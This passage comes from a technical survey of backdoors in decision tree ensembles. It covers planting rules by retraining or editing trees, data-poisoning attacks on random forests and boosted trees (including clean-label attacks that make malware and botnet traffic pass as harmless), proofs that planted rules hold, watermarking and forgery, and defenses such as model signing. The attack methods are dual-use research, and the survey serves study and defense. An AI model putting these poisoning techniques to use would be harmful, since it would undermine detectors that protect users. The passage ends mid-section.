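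Huang and colleagues therefore add the samples after the draw, so that each one goes only to the tree whose path needs it. As in editing, the planter needs to change only a majority of the trees, each with part of the rule. XGBoost normally trains all its trees on the same records, so they suggest adding samples to that common set, and adding more if the first ones are not enough. Their experiments cover only random forests.

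### Retraining compared with editing

With one rule, retraining worked as well as editing. All the forests gave the target label to every triggered input. The table shows averages over 20 random rules:

| Dataset | Added samples per tree | Added samples per unlearned path | Clean accuracy, before and after | Seconds to retrain | Seconds to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2.8 | 1.33 | 0.954, 0.953 | 0.117 | 0.056 |
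| Breast cancer | 10.6 | 1.61 | 0.952, 0.951 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Cod-RNA | 511 | 1.31 | 0.961, 0.961 | 383 | 49 |
| MNIST | 2,501 | 1.04 | 0.943, 0.943 | 15,261 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 497 | 1.33 | 0.990, 0.990 | 1,001 | 173 |
| Microsoft malware | 1,622 | 1.00 | 0.710, 0.710 | 1,289 | 489 |

The added samples make up 1% to 4% of each tree's data. On the malware data, one sample per path was almost always enough, so the trees rarely needed a second round. The experiments don't show whether fewer samples would have worked, because the first round already adds one for every unlearned path.

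Retraining took between two and eight times as long as editing. For the MNIST forest, retraining took over four hours and editing took half an hour. Each round of retraining rebuilds a tree from some 60,000 images, while editing adds a few nodes to an existing tree. Retraining also disturbs a single tree more than editing does. On Iris, retraining lowered the accuracy of single trees from 0.956 to 0.948, while editing left it unchanged.

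The gap in reliability opened when the researchers planted several rules at once. On the Sensorless data, the share of triggered inputs that got the target label fell as follows:

| Number of rules | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Editing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the malware data, retraining still reached 0.998 with nine rules, but it needed 19,875 added samples per tree, about 41% of the original training set, and clean accuracy fell by 0.0058. Editing also lost most of its speed advantage, since retraining with nine rules took 21,024 seconds on Sensorless and 52,500 on the malware data, only 27% and 15% longer than editing. One lasting advantage of retraining is that its trees stay within the depth limit set for training, which edited trees can exceed.

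### Why retraining cannot guarantee success

If the loop stops because no unlearned paths remain in any of the retrained trees, the planter has the same proof as after editing, but Huang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the loop will get that far.

A few new records can change which test the algorithm ranks best at a node near the root. The new test changes the paths below that node, and some of the new paths may be unlearned. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* measures how easily this happens in boosted trees. Adding or deleting a single record rarely changed the best test at a node, but when 0.1% to 1% of the training data changed, a different test usually became the best, most often the one previously ranked second.

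The depth limit is probably another obstacle. A tree at its maximum depth cannot add the test that would separate a triggered record from its neighbours, so the leaf keeps the majority label. Whatever the cause, the loop must have hit its own limit on Sensorless with unlearned paths left in some of the 101 trees, because otherwise the figure would have been 1.000 rather than 0.889.

Huang and colleagues describe both of their methods as polynomial-time, but only editing is certain to plant the rule within that time. Each round of retraining, which they treat as a baseline, takes polynomial time, but no one has proved a bound on the number of rounds needed. The preset limit on rounds ensures that the program stops, but not that it has planted the rule.

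### Poisoning without seeing the trees

An attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset gets only one attempt. They choose a trigger, add it to a fixed share of the records (the poisoning rate), and wait for a victim to train a model on the data.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tried this on random forests of 100 trees. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. They put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0.

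| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Success on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 1.0000 | 0.9480 | 0.9475 |
| MNIST | 10% | 1.0000 | 0.9445 | 0.9475 |
| MNIST | 20% | 1.0000 | 0.9425 | 0.9475 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.9922 | 0.8455 | 0.8455 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 1.0000 | 0.8385 | 0.8455 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 1.0000 | 0.8445 | 0.8455 |

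The one imperfect score corresponds to 14 failures in 1,800 triggered images. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few thousandths in accuracy mean little.

In the same study, giving random wrong labels to 20% of the training images lowered the forests' accuracy by at most 0.0075. Scattered errors do little harm to a forest because they cancel out in the vote. The poisoned images, however, all have the same white pixels and the same label, so one test on a corner pixel can separate hundreds of them from the rest, and tree-building algorithms search for such tests.

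*CatBack* (November 2025) works at lower poisoning rates and on tables that mix numbers with categories such as occupation. The attacker converts each category into a number based on how common it is, trains a neural network on the data, and uses the network's gradients to find a single shift that moves records towards the target label. They add this shift to some of the records, relabel them, and convert the table back to its original form. XGBoost has no gradients for designing the shift, so the researchers designed it on a neural network called TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table.

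The backdoor also worked on data about forest cover and credit card fraud. At 1% poisoning, XGBoost gave the target label to at least 99.8% of triggered inputs, a higher rate than on the two earlier datasets. Clean accuracy never fell by a full percentage point on any of the four. In a harder test, the attacker saw only a tenth of the data and poisoned 2% of it. The success rate then ranged from 82.7% to almost 100% across five datasets.

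CatBack's elaborate design seems unnecessary for trees. In XGBoost with 2% of the training data poisoned, a simple trigger that sets about 8% of the features to fixed values succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of triggered inputs, compared with 97.3% to 100% for CatBack. The choice of trigger still matters, since an earlier attack called Tabdoor succeeded on only 18.6% on one of the datasets, census records on income.

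The simple trigger, like the rules that Huang and colleagues plant, requires certain features to take certain values. The CatBack trigger instead adds the same amount to every record, so a feature that starts at 10 in one record and 50 in another still ends up at different values, and no fixed set of ranges describes the result. A method that searches a model for rules like Huang and colleagues' could therefore miss it.

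### Adding and deleting a backdoor in boosted trees

An attacker can also poison boosted trees after training, through the update method in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (February 2025). When new records arrive, the program goes through each tree from the root down and checks whether each test is still among the best for the enlarged dataset. If a test fails this check, the program rebuilds the branch below it. Finally, it recalculates the numbers in the leaves. Deletion works the same way, with the records subtracted.

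In the backdoor experiment, the share of triggered inputs that received the target label changed as follows:

| Dataset | Clean model | After adding the records | After deleting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits (handwritten digits) | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits (digits written with a pen) | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter (printed letters) | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% |

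Clean accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. The rates after deletion are slightly higher than in the clean models, perhaps because the program can keep a test that is no longer quite the best, so some tests chosen because of the poisoned records may remain. A more basic limitation of deletion as a remedy is that the owner must know which records to delete.

### Malware and network traffic

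Tests on security data go back at least to 2019, when *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* hid a trigger in a packet's "time to live", a counter that limits how many routers may pass the packet on. In ordinary traffic, all packets of a connection start with the same value. The researchers changed the first packet's value by one and trained the forest to treat connections with varying values as harmless. On two public datasets of more than two million connections each, forests of 100 trees classified all the triggered attacks as harmless, with accuracies on clean data of 0.990 and 0.997. Varying values make a good trigger because an attacker can easily produce them, yet only 7 connections in one dataset and 965 in the other had them by chance.

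That attack relied on control over the labels. Makers of malware detectors often collect files from services that accept samples from anyone, and several antivirus engines label the files, so an attacker can submit a file but cannot choose its label. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) described a clean-label attack, which does not require control over the labels. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless files, which the engines correctly label as harmless. The model learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, and the attacker later adds the trigger to malware so that the model will classify it as harmless.

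The test of this attack used EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, and LightGBM, a popular program for training boosted trees. With a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351 and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set), the model detected less than 3% of the triggered malware that a clean model would have caught. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1% on average.

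In that experiment, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. A real attacker has to produce a working program, and Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that their tool could change in arbitrary Windows programs. With those features and the same poisoning rate, the model still detected 56% of triggered malware under their strongest strategy. Under the strategy that best disguised the poisoned files, the model detected 83%, but a filter for unusual records found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files. The trigger also broke some of the malware. Among files that the tool altered successfully, 61% to 66% were still malicious when run. Severi and colleagues also attacked a random forest that detects malicious PDF files. With 1.5% poisoning, the forest caught 21% of triggered malware on average. EMBER's successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), still uses the same kind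 of model as its benchmark and comes with 14 LightGBM classifiers.

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) presents a clean-label attack on boosted trees that detect infected computers from their network traffic. The attacker can add connections but cannot remove or alter existing ones, so the trigger has to be a burst of real connections that pushes eight chosen features, such as the number of bytes sent in 30 seconds, to the desired values. On traffic from the Neris botnet, up to 70% of triggered malicious traffic passed as harmless at 0.1% poisoning, and 95% at 1%. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, changed by less than 0.037 on average.

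*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates after poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. The paper studies neural networks, and nobody has shown that so little poisoned data is enough for trees.

### Test scores, proofs and real cases

All these attacks use the same mechanism as the retraining loop. Records with the trigger and the target label enter the training data, and the algorithm builds tests that separate them from the rest. But the attackers add a fixed share of records without checking which paths are still unlearned, so they have only a success rate on a sample, not proof that every triggered input will succeed.

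If the backdoor works on all of $n$ randomly chosen triggered inputs, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For the 1,800 triggered images in the study by Khan and Abusaqer, that is 0.17%. The bound only covers inputs like the ones in the test set. An unusual input might take a path that no test image took, and that path could end in any label. Someone who has the poisoned forest could afterwards examine its paths and try to prove that the backdoor never fails, but none of these researchers did so.

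None of the studies documents a backdoored tree model in real use. The researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, and the attack routes they discuss, such as the poisoned public datasets in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, are hypothetical. *CatBack* comes closest to a field test. The researchers uploaded poisoned tables to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. At 2% poisoning, the resulting models gave the target label to 97% to 100% of triggered inputs, and the service issued no warning. AutoML chooses the type of model itself, so the result may not apply to trees.

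The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because the victim of a good backdoor has little reason to look for it, and a company that found one might prefer not to disclose it.

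## Checking that a known rule holds, and honest uses of planted rules

A planted rule can be useful to a forest's owner as well as to an attacker. Huang and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where an expert may know something that a small training set does not show. An honest planter discloses the rule and then has to convince others, such as the hospital that will use the forest, that the forest obeys it.

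### Samples and proofs

The verifiability test checks a rule only on a sample of triggered inputs, so it can miss rare failures. Suppose a forest gives the wrong label only to triggered inputs that meet 20 particular conditions, and each condition independently holds for half of them. About one triggered input in a million fails, so a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing a failure.

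An owner whose inputs resemble the test set may not care about one failure in a million. But someone who wants the rule to fail can read the trees, look for a combination of paths that leads to the wrong label, and build an input that follows it. Only a proof that covers every input rules this out.

### Why one tree is easy and a forest is hard

To prove that a rule holds for a single tree, the checker makes the same quick path comparison that a planter makes before editing. The rule holds if there are no unlearned paths. If there is one, the checker can construct a counterexample by choosing, for each feature, a value that both the path and the rule permit.

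In a forest, a wrong path in one tree doesn't prove that the rule fails, because the other trees can outvote it. A counterexample needs wrong paths in enough trees to change the vote, and those paths must be compatible with each other and with the rule. The checker may therefore have to consider combinations of paths, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.

No known method avoids this in all cases, because the problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because anyone can confirm a counterexample by running it through the forest. To see that it is as hard as any problem in coNP, take a 3-SAT formula with $n$ clauses and build a forest of $2n-1$ trees:

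- For each clause, add a tree of depth at most 3 that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.
- Add $n-1$ trees that consist of a single leaf and always vote 0.

Label 1 needs $n$ votes to win, and only the $n$ clause trees can vote for it, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when all the clauses are true. The rule "every input gets label 0" therefore holds if and only if no choice of values satisfies the formula. This means a fast method for checking rules in forests would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

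The three-clause formula used earlier to introduce 3-SAT gives a forest of five trees. An input with $x_1$ and $x_2$ true and $x_3$ false gets label 1 by three votes to two, so the rule fails. This rule has an empty condition, but it doesn't need to, since one can add a feature that no tree tests and make the rule require a value for it.

Checking remains hard even when the question is restricted to local robustness. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes robustness checking for tree ensembles as NP-hard for every attacker defined by a limit on how far an input may move. The label is NP when the question is whether a counterexample exists, and coNP when the question is whether the rule holds.

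### Giving the question to a solver

A checker can still test the rule by giving a SAT solver a logical formula that describes a counterexample, which is an input that meets the rule's condition but doesn't get the target label. The rule fails if the solver finds such an input and holds for every input if the solver determines that none exists.

Take a forest of $n$ trees with two labels. For each tree $T_k$, introduce a variable $v_k$ that stands for "this tree votes against the target label". Write $P_k$ for the paths of $T_k$ that end in the target label, $pre(\sigma)$ for the tests on a path $\sigma$, and $pre(\kappa)$ for the condition of the rule. The formula is

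$$pre(\kappa) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} \bigwedge_{\sigma \in P_k} \big(\neg v_k \vee \neg pre(\sigma)\big) \;\wedge\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k \ge \frac{n}{2}$$

The first part requires the input to meet the condition. The second part ensures that if $v_k$ is true, the input follows none of the paths in $T_k$ that end in the target label, so it must follow one that ends in the other label. The last part requires at least half of the trees to vote against the target, so a tie counts as a failure.

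Each bracket in the second part is an ordinary clause, because an input misses a path if it fails the first test, or the second, and so on. Standard translations also turn the count into clauses, using some extra variables. A SAT solver handles only true/false variables, so each numerical test, such as "petal length ≤ 2.6", becomes one. Additional clauses keep these variables consistent, for example by requiring "petal length ≤ 4.95" to be true whenever "petal length ≤ 2.6" is. With more than two labels, the checker has to compare the target label's votes with those of each other label.

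The formula needs only one clause per path, rather than one per combination of paths, so a forest of 200 trees with 2,400 paths each gives at most 480,000 such clauses. Writing the formula is therefore quick, and all the difficulty is in solving it.

### The majority certificate

A solver is often unnecessary, because the forest obeys the rule whenever more than half of its trees individually obey it. A list of such trees is a majority certificate. Checking it requires only running the single-tree path comparison on each tree listed. The planter does not have to supply the list, because a checker can test every tree and count how many pass.

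Planting a rule by editing trees always produces a certificate that the rule holds, because each edited tree obeys a partial rule with fewer conditions and therefore obeys the full rule. Planting by retraining produces a certificate only if the retraining loop continues until no unlearned paths remain.

A similar check works for boosted trees with two labels. In each tree, it finds the leaf least favourable to the target label among those that triggered inputs can reach, then adds up the values of these leaves. If the total still favours the target label, the rule holds.

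Both checks can fail to confirm a rule that does hold. PyXAI's *Building Random Forests*, a tutorial for a Python library that explains the predictions of tree models, contains a forest small enough to see how. Its three trees decide whether an orchid belongs to the genus Cattleya, from four yes-or-no features:

- $x_1$: it has fragrant flowers.
- $x_2$: it has one or two leaves.
- $x_3$: it has large flowers.
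- $x_4$: it is sympodial, which means that it grows sideways through a series of new shoots.

The trees vote for Cattleya under these conditions:

- $T_1$: $x_4$ is true, and either $x_2$ is false or $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true.
- $T_2$: $x_2$ is true, or $x_1$ and $x_4$ are both true.
- $T_3$: if the flowers are large, $x_2$ and $x_4$ must both be true. If they are not, $x_1$ must be true, and either $x_2$ must be false or $x_4$ true.

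Consider the rule "if $x_1$ and $x_4$, then Cattleya". It leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ free, so there are four kinds of orchid to check:

| One or two leaves | Large flowers | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | $T_3$ | Votes for Cattleya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Cattleya wins every time, so the forest obeys the rule, even though only $T_2$ obeys it on its own. $T_1$ and $T_3$ each break the rule for one kind of orchid, but the forest still obeys it because those two kinds are different. The majority certificate doesn't account for which inputs each tree gets wrong, so it can't show that the rule holds here.

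Adding a third condition restores the certificate. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are true, then $T_2$ and $T_3$ always vote for Cattleya. PyXAI also gives the example of a rule with $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, where the same two trees' votes for Cattleya are enough even when $T_1$ votes against it.

The SAT formula is enough to prove the original two-condition rule. When $x_1$ and $x_4$ are true, the clauses for $T_2$ prevent it from voting against Cattleya, so the rule could fail only if both $T_1$ and $T_3$ did. But $T_1$ votes against only when there are one or two leaves and small flowers, and $T_3$ requires the opposite on both counts. The solver reaches this contradiction without guessing the value of any variable.

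One can also prove the rule by splitting it into two cases. If the orchid has one or two leaves, $T_2$ and $T_3$ provide a majority certificate, and otherwise $T_1$ and $T_2$ do. In a large forest, however, a checker may have to split the cases repeatedly, and each split can double their number, so the running time can again be exponential.

### Planting local robustness

One honest use of planting is to add local robustness rules, so that inputs within a distance $d$ of a selected input get the same label as that input.

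Huang and colleagues tested this on their six datasets with 200 randomly chosen training samples from each. To measure robustness at a sample, they drew a large number of random inputs, for example 50,000, from within distance $d$ and calculated the share with the right label. They set $d$ for each dataset from their experience of typical attacks. The table shows averages over the 200 samples:

| Dataset | $d$ | Robustness: original, retrained, edited | Clean accuracy: original, retrained, edited |
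|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.6 | 0.956, 0.975, 1.000 | 0.954, 0.954, 0.954 |
| Breast cancer | 0.5 | 0.942, 0.954, 1.000 | 0.952, 0.952, 0.947 |
| Cod-RNA | 0.05 | 0.919, 0.932, 1.000 | 0.961, 0.961, 0.960 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.937, 0.997, 1.000 | 0.943, 0.947, 0.942 |
| Sensorless | 0.01 | 0.928, 0.951, 1.000 | 0.990, 0.990, 0.990 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.1 | 0.725, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.710, 0.710, 0.694 |

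Editing reached 1.000 in every case. The construction establishes that no counterexample exists, which random samples alone could not do. The planter makes the inserted ranges at least as wide as the distance $d$, so in a majority of the trees every nearby input ends at a leaf with the right label. Retraining usually scores below 1.000 because it adds only exact points.

Accuracy fell most on the malware data, by 1.6 percentage points. On the breast cancer data it fell by 0.5 percentage points, which is less than one of the 171 test cases. The loss can stay small because a robustness rule restricts every feature. Most paths in a tree lead far from the selected input, so they contradict the rule and need no edit. This advantage disappears if the planter gives each tree only one condition, as one might for a backdoor, because many more clean inputs then meet it.

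Huang and colleagues also compared their methods with a training algorithm that picks each test by how well it holds up under the worst small change to the input. It worked well only with two labels, so they report three datasets:

| Dataset | Robustness: edited forest, robust trees | Clean accuracy: edited forest, robust trees |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.000, 0.985 | 0.947, 0.965 |
| Cod-RNA | 1.000, 0.865 | 0.960, 0.863 |
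| Microsoft malware | 1.000, 0.790 | 0.694, 0.718 |

On Cod-RNA, the robust trees did worse than even the original forest on both measures. On the other two datasets, they were more accurate than the edited forest but less robust. The comparison favours editing, because the planter knew which samples would be evaluated and planted a rule for each, whereas the robust trees had to protect all inputs at once. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the training algorithm improves a model's overall robustness more efficiently, and recommend planting for a few particularly important inputs.

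Planting robustness around every training sample would also create contradictions. Two samples with different labels cannot both be robust if some input lies within distance $d$ of both. With $d = 0.6$ on Iris, such an input exists whenever a versicolor and a virginica differ by at most 1.2 on each of the four measurements, as many pairs do.

One can also train the forest so that anyone can check its robustness quickly. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces "large-spread" forests, in which different trees never use similar thresholds for the same feature. If an attacker can change a feature by at most $k$, and its thresholds in different trees are more than $2k$ apart, changing that feature can affect at most one tree. The checker can then work out separately how an attacker might flip each tree and add up the results, which takes polynomial time.

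The researchers obtain such forests by pruning ordinary ones. In their experiments, pruning reduced accuracy by a limited amount and usually made the forests more robust. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extends the idea from majority votes to boosted trees.

The method does not carry over to backdoor rules, because they leave most features free. A free feature can change by any amount and cross thresholds in many trees at once. Editing the trees also makes it harder to keep a large spread, because the planter inserts identical thresholds for the same feature in many trees.

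### A signature in the votes

A planted pattern can also help prove who owns a model. Random forests take little compute to train, but their training data may have taken years to collect and label, so a stolen forest can be a real loss. *Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to hide an owner's signature in a random forest. The preprint dates from October 2024, and a revised version appeared at the EDBT database conference in March 2025.

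The signature is a secret string of bits, one for each tree. The owner also picks a secret "trigger set", typically 2% of the training data. Despite the name, these are ordinary records with no added pattern. A tree whose bit is 0 must classify every record in the trigger set correctly, and a tree whose bit is 1 must misclassify them all.

For a problem with two labels, the owner builds the forest like this:

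1. Train a group of trees, one for each 0 in the signature. If any tree misclassifies a trigger record, give the trigger records more weight and train the group again.
2. Flip the labels of the trigger records.
3. Train a second group in the same way, with one tree for each 1 in the signature, until all of its trees reproduce the flipped labels.
4. Assemble the forest by taking each tree from the group that its bit indicates.

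These forests train every tree on all the records and vary only the features, so no tree misses a trigger record by chance. The trees with forced errors tend to grow larger, which could reveal the signature. To prevent this, the owner limits the depth and number of leaves in both groups to slightly below what an ordinary forest would have.

If the owner, Alice, later suspects that Bob is using her forest, she gives the signature and the trigger set to a legal authority. The authority mixes the trigger records with other test data, sends everything to Bob's model, and checks whether each tree classifies the trigger records as its signature bit requires.

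Calzavara and colleagues tested the scheme on breast cancer data, the digits 2 and 6 from MNIST, and ijcnn1, a dataset with 20,000 records and 22 features. Accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points, and the loss was negligible when the trigger set was no larger than 2% of the training data. Training took 20 seconds for the digits and 27 for ijcnn1, compared with two seconds for an ordinary forest.

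Calzavara and colleagues also tried to infer the signature from tree size, guessing 1 for every tree larger than average and 0 for the others. The number of leaves was of little use. Depth worked somewhat better, with correct guesses for 57 of 90 trees on the digits and 46 of 70 on breast cancer, but only 40 of 80 on ijcnn1. They call the attack ineffective. It does not come close to recovering a whole signature, although two of these results are better than one would expect from random guessing.

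The scheme requires the authority to see every tree's vote, which a service that returns only the final label would not show. Calzavara and colleagues also assume that the thief does not modify the forest, which they admit is a strong assumption. Reordering the trees would scramble the signature without changing any prediction.

They argue that Bob cannot recognise the trigger records during the check because these come from the same source as ordinary data, but he could identify them from the trees' votes. If half the bits are 1, the trees split evenly on every trigger record, and all trigger records with the same true label produce the same pattern of votes. An accurate forest rarely splits evenly on ordinary records, let alone in the same way each time. Bob could look for this pattern and falsify the answers.

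### Forging a signature

Bob might also claim that the forest is his own. He would invent a signature and look for inputs on which the trees happen to vote as it prescribes. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with two trees:

- The first votes $+1$ if $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 \le 3$, or if $x_1 > 5$ and $x_3 > 7$.
- The second votes $-1$ if $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 > 4$, or if $x_1 > 2$ and $x_3 \le 6$.

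For the fake signature 01 and the true label $+1$, Bob needs an input that gets $+1$ from the first tree and $-1$ from the second, such as $(4, 3, 5)$. With many trees, finding such an input means solving a large logical formula.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by using one tree for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. The signature is all zeros and the true label is $+1$, so a matching input must get $+1$ from every tree. Such an input makes every clause true, so finding one solves the formula. They conclude that no polynomial-time method for forgery exists, but this follows only if P and NP are different.

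The proof also concerns specially constructed trees. In an ordinary trained forest, an all-zero signature would be the easiest to forge, because any record that every tree classifies correctly matches it. Bob could also pick a single input and claim the trees' votes on it as his signature. The authority therefore has to require a large trigger set and a signature with a good mixture of zeros and ones, and it should also require owners to register their signatures in advance.

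To find out how hard forgery is in practice, Calzavara and colleagues generated ten random signatures for each forest and used Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Starting from each test record, the solver searched for a matching input in which no feature had moved by more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results differed greatly between datasets:

- **Breast cancer:** even with $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the forged set reached at most 14% of the size of the real one. For most of the formulas, the solver found no solution.
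- **ijcnn1:** the forged set averaged 1% of the real one's size with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the search took more than four hours for a single signature. This forest has more than twice as many leaves as the others.
- **MNIST digits:** the solver produced forged sets about as large as the real one once $\varepsilon$ reached 0.7.

NP-hardness did not stop the forger on the digits. The forged images were blurry, though, and an ordinary forest classified only 62% of them correctly, compared with 99% of the real trigger set. An authority that examines the records would probably notice. On ijcnn1 the obstacle was computing time, and a thief might wait much longer than four hours if the model were valuable.

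### Watermarks for boosted trees

This scheme does not work for boosted trees, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the owner cannot simply combine trees from two separately trained groups. An earlier method for boosted trees, from 2022, embeds a watermark designed to break when someone alters the model. It reveals tampering but does not help an owner identify a stolen and modified copy.

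In *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025) presented what they describe as the first watermark for boosted trees that is meant to survive changes to the model. The paper appeared in November 2025 and was published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The owner chooses some records and trains the model further on them with wrong labels. Each record can carry one bit, with a changed label for 1 and an unchanged label for 0. The update rebuilds branches inside the existing trees, because a thief could easily prune trees added at the end.

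The choice of records affects both the accuracy of the model and the strength of the watermark. Chung and colleagues compared four options:

- records that the model already misclassifies
- outliers far from all other records
- records at the centre of a cluster, with their neighbours added under the correct labels to limit the damage
- records that the model classifies correctly but with little confidence

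The first option risks false accusations, because other people's models often make the same mistakes on difficult records. The owner therefore trains the model to give a different wrong label from the one it gave before.

On average over six datasets, low-confidence records were the easiest to mark when the owner used data separate from the training set. With a watermark a tenth the size of the training set, 94.7% of the low-confidence records took the new label, compared with 80.0% of randomly chosen records. After further training on clean data, 88.8% of the successful marks remained, compared with 68.4% for the random records. On a dataset of digits written with a pen, where every method embedded all its marks, clean accuracy was about 0.97 with the smallest watermark and 0.96 with the largest.

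Chung and colleagues point out that, unlike editing, this method does not guarantee that any particular record will get its new label. Repeating the marked records in the training data raises the success rate but lowers accuracy somewhat. Their experiments cover further training by a thief but not forgery, so it is unclear how well a boosted model's watermark would withstand a rival claim of ownership.

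## Testing a forest without knowing the rule

The recipient of a forest usually has no particular rule to check. The tests they can run depend on what they have besides the forest, and the table starts with the least demanding:

| Test | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|
| Compare the file with a trusted copy | a signature, a hash or the original file |
| Train a second forest | clean training data |
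| Plot the effect of each feature | the forest's votes and some clean data |
| Prune the trees | the model file and some clean data |
| Count the records at each leaf | the model file and, ideally, the exact training data |
| Look for unusual inputs | the votes or paths, clean data, and inputs that carry the trigger |

### Comparing the forest with a trusted copy

A hash is a short string computed from the forest's file, and it changes if anyone alters even one leaf. A digital signature ties the hash to the person or organisation that issued the file, and checking either one takes seconds.

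Standard tools for signing models are recent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of a free tool in April 2025. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it, with project leads from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. It accepts models of any format and size, including tree ensembles. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the commands. To verify a model, the user supplies the file, the signature, the signer's expected identity, and the login provider that vouches for that identity.

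In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) released a specification for model signatures, intended to work across tools and vendors, and described it as ready for adoption. Its case study of Kaggle recommends signing with Sigstore to other dataset and model hosts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signatures as a foundation for tamper-proof records of how a model was made.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a valid signature confirms that a model is exactly what its creators intended. Checking the signature therefore reveals an employee's edits to a stored forest after signing, but does not protect against a training service that plants a rule before signing. Sharif's 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is not a standard, proposes adding signed statements about the training data. These would identify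 the data but not show that they were clean.

An owner who still has the original file can both detect a change and recover the rule by comparing the two forests tree by tree. Editing only adds nodes, so the comparison shows every inserted test. The conditions inserted in the 101 edited trees of a 200-tree forest together make up the whole rule, so the owner doesn't need a solver. The comparison is less useful after retraining, which makes small changes throughout the trees.

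A customer who can only query a forest, for example through a web service, cannot compute its hash. In *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, Zhao, Lao and Li (2022) propose embedding a signature in the trees that such a customer can verify with a few queries. A planted rule might survive this check, because the edits of Huang and colleagues change answers only inside the inserted ranges. A query reveals them only if it falls inside one of those ranges.

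### Training a second forest

A customer who sent data to a training service can train their own forest on the same data. If the service discloses its program, its settings and its random seed (the number that determines all random choices), the new forest should match the delivered one at every test, so any difference needs an explanation.

Without the seed, two honest forests differ in almost every tree, so the customer can compare only their predictions. Measuring accuracy on clean data will not expose a backdoor that leaves that accuracy unchanged. The customer could run both forests on incoming data and examine the inputs on which they disagree. These would normally include inputs that successfully trigger the backdoor, along with ordinary inputs that are hard to classify. It would be simpler to discard the delivered forest and use the new one.

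None of this helps if the training data are poisoned, because the second forest will learn the same backdoor. The owner must first find the poisoned records, and can then remove their effect by retraining without them or by using the deletion method in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*.

### Plotting one feature at a time

*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* recommends partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output depends on a single feature. To compute a point on the plot, set feature $i$ to the value $w$ in every record, leave the other features alone, and average the model's outputs:

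$$PDP_i(w) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}, w, X_{i+1}, \dots, X_n)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of trees that vote "attack". The researchers showed the plot for a backdoored neural network, but the method works for any classifier. The trigger was a small variation in the packets' time to live. This variation should have almost no effect on whether traffic looks malicious, but the plot had a deep notch at certain low values, where the network classified most traffic as harmless.

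A strange plot does not necessarily mean a backdoor. The average time to live also had a strong, counterintuitive effect in both the researchers' random forest and their neural network, because attack and normal traffic in the datasets happened to have different values. An attacker could exploit that pattern too, so the researchers consider it worth fixing whatever its origin. They also advise against giving a model every available feature, since their backdoor was possible only because the model used time to live.

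The plots could, in principle, expose a rule divided among the trees. Suppose 34 of 200 trees contain a condition on feature A, and the target label gets 10% of the votes on average. Setting A to the trigger value makes those 34 trees vote for the target label, which raises its average share to about 25%. Evenly spaced test values could miss a very narrow trigger range, but someone with the model file can try one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. Neither paper tested the plots on an edited forest.

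### Why ordinary pruning fails

Reduced error pruning is a standard way to simplify a tree that fits its training data too closely. It requires a validation set, which is clean data that the training did not use:

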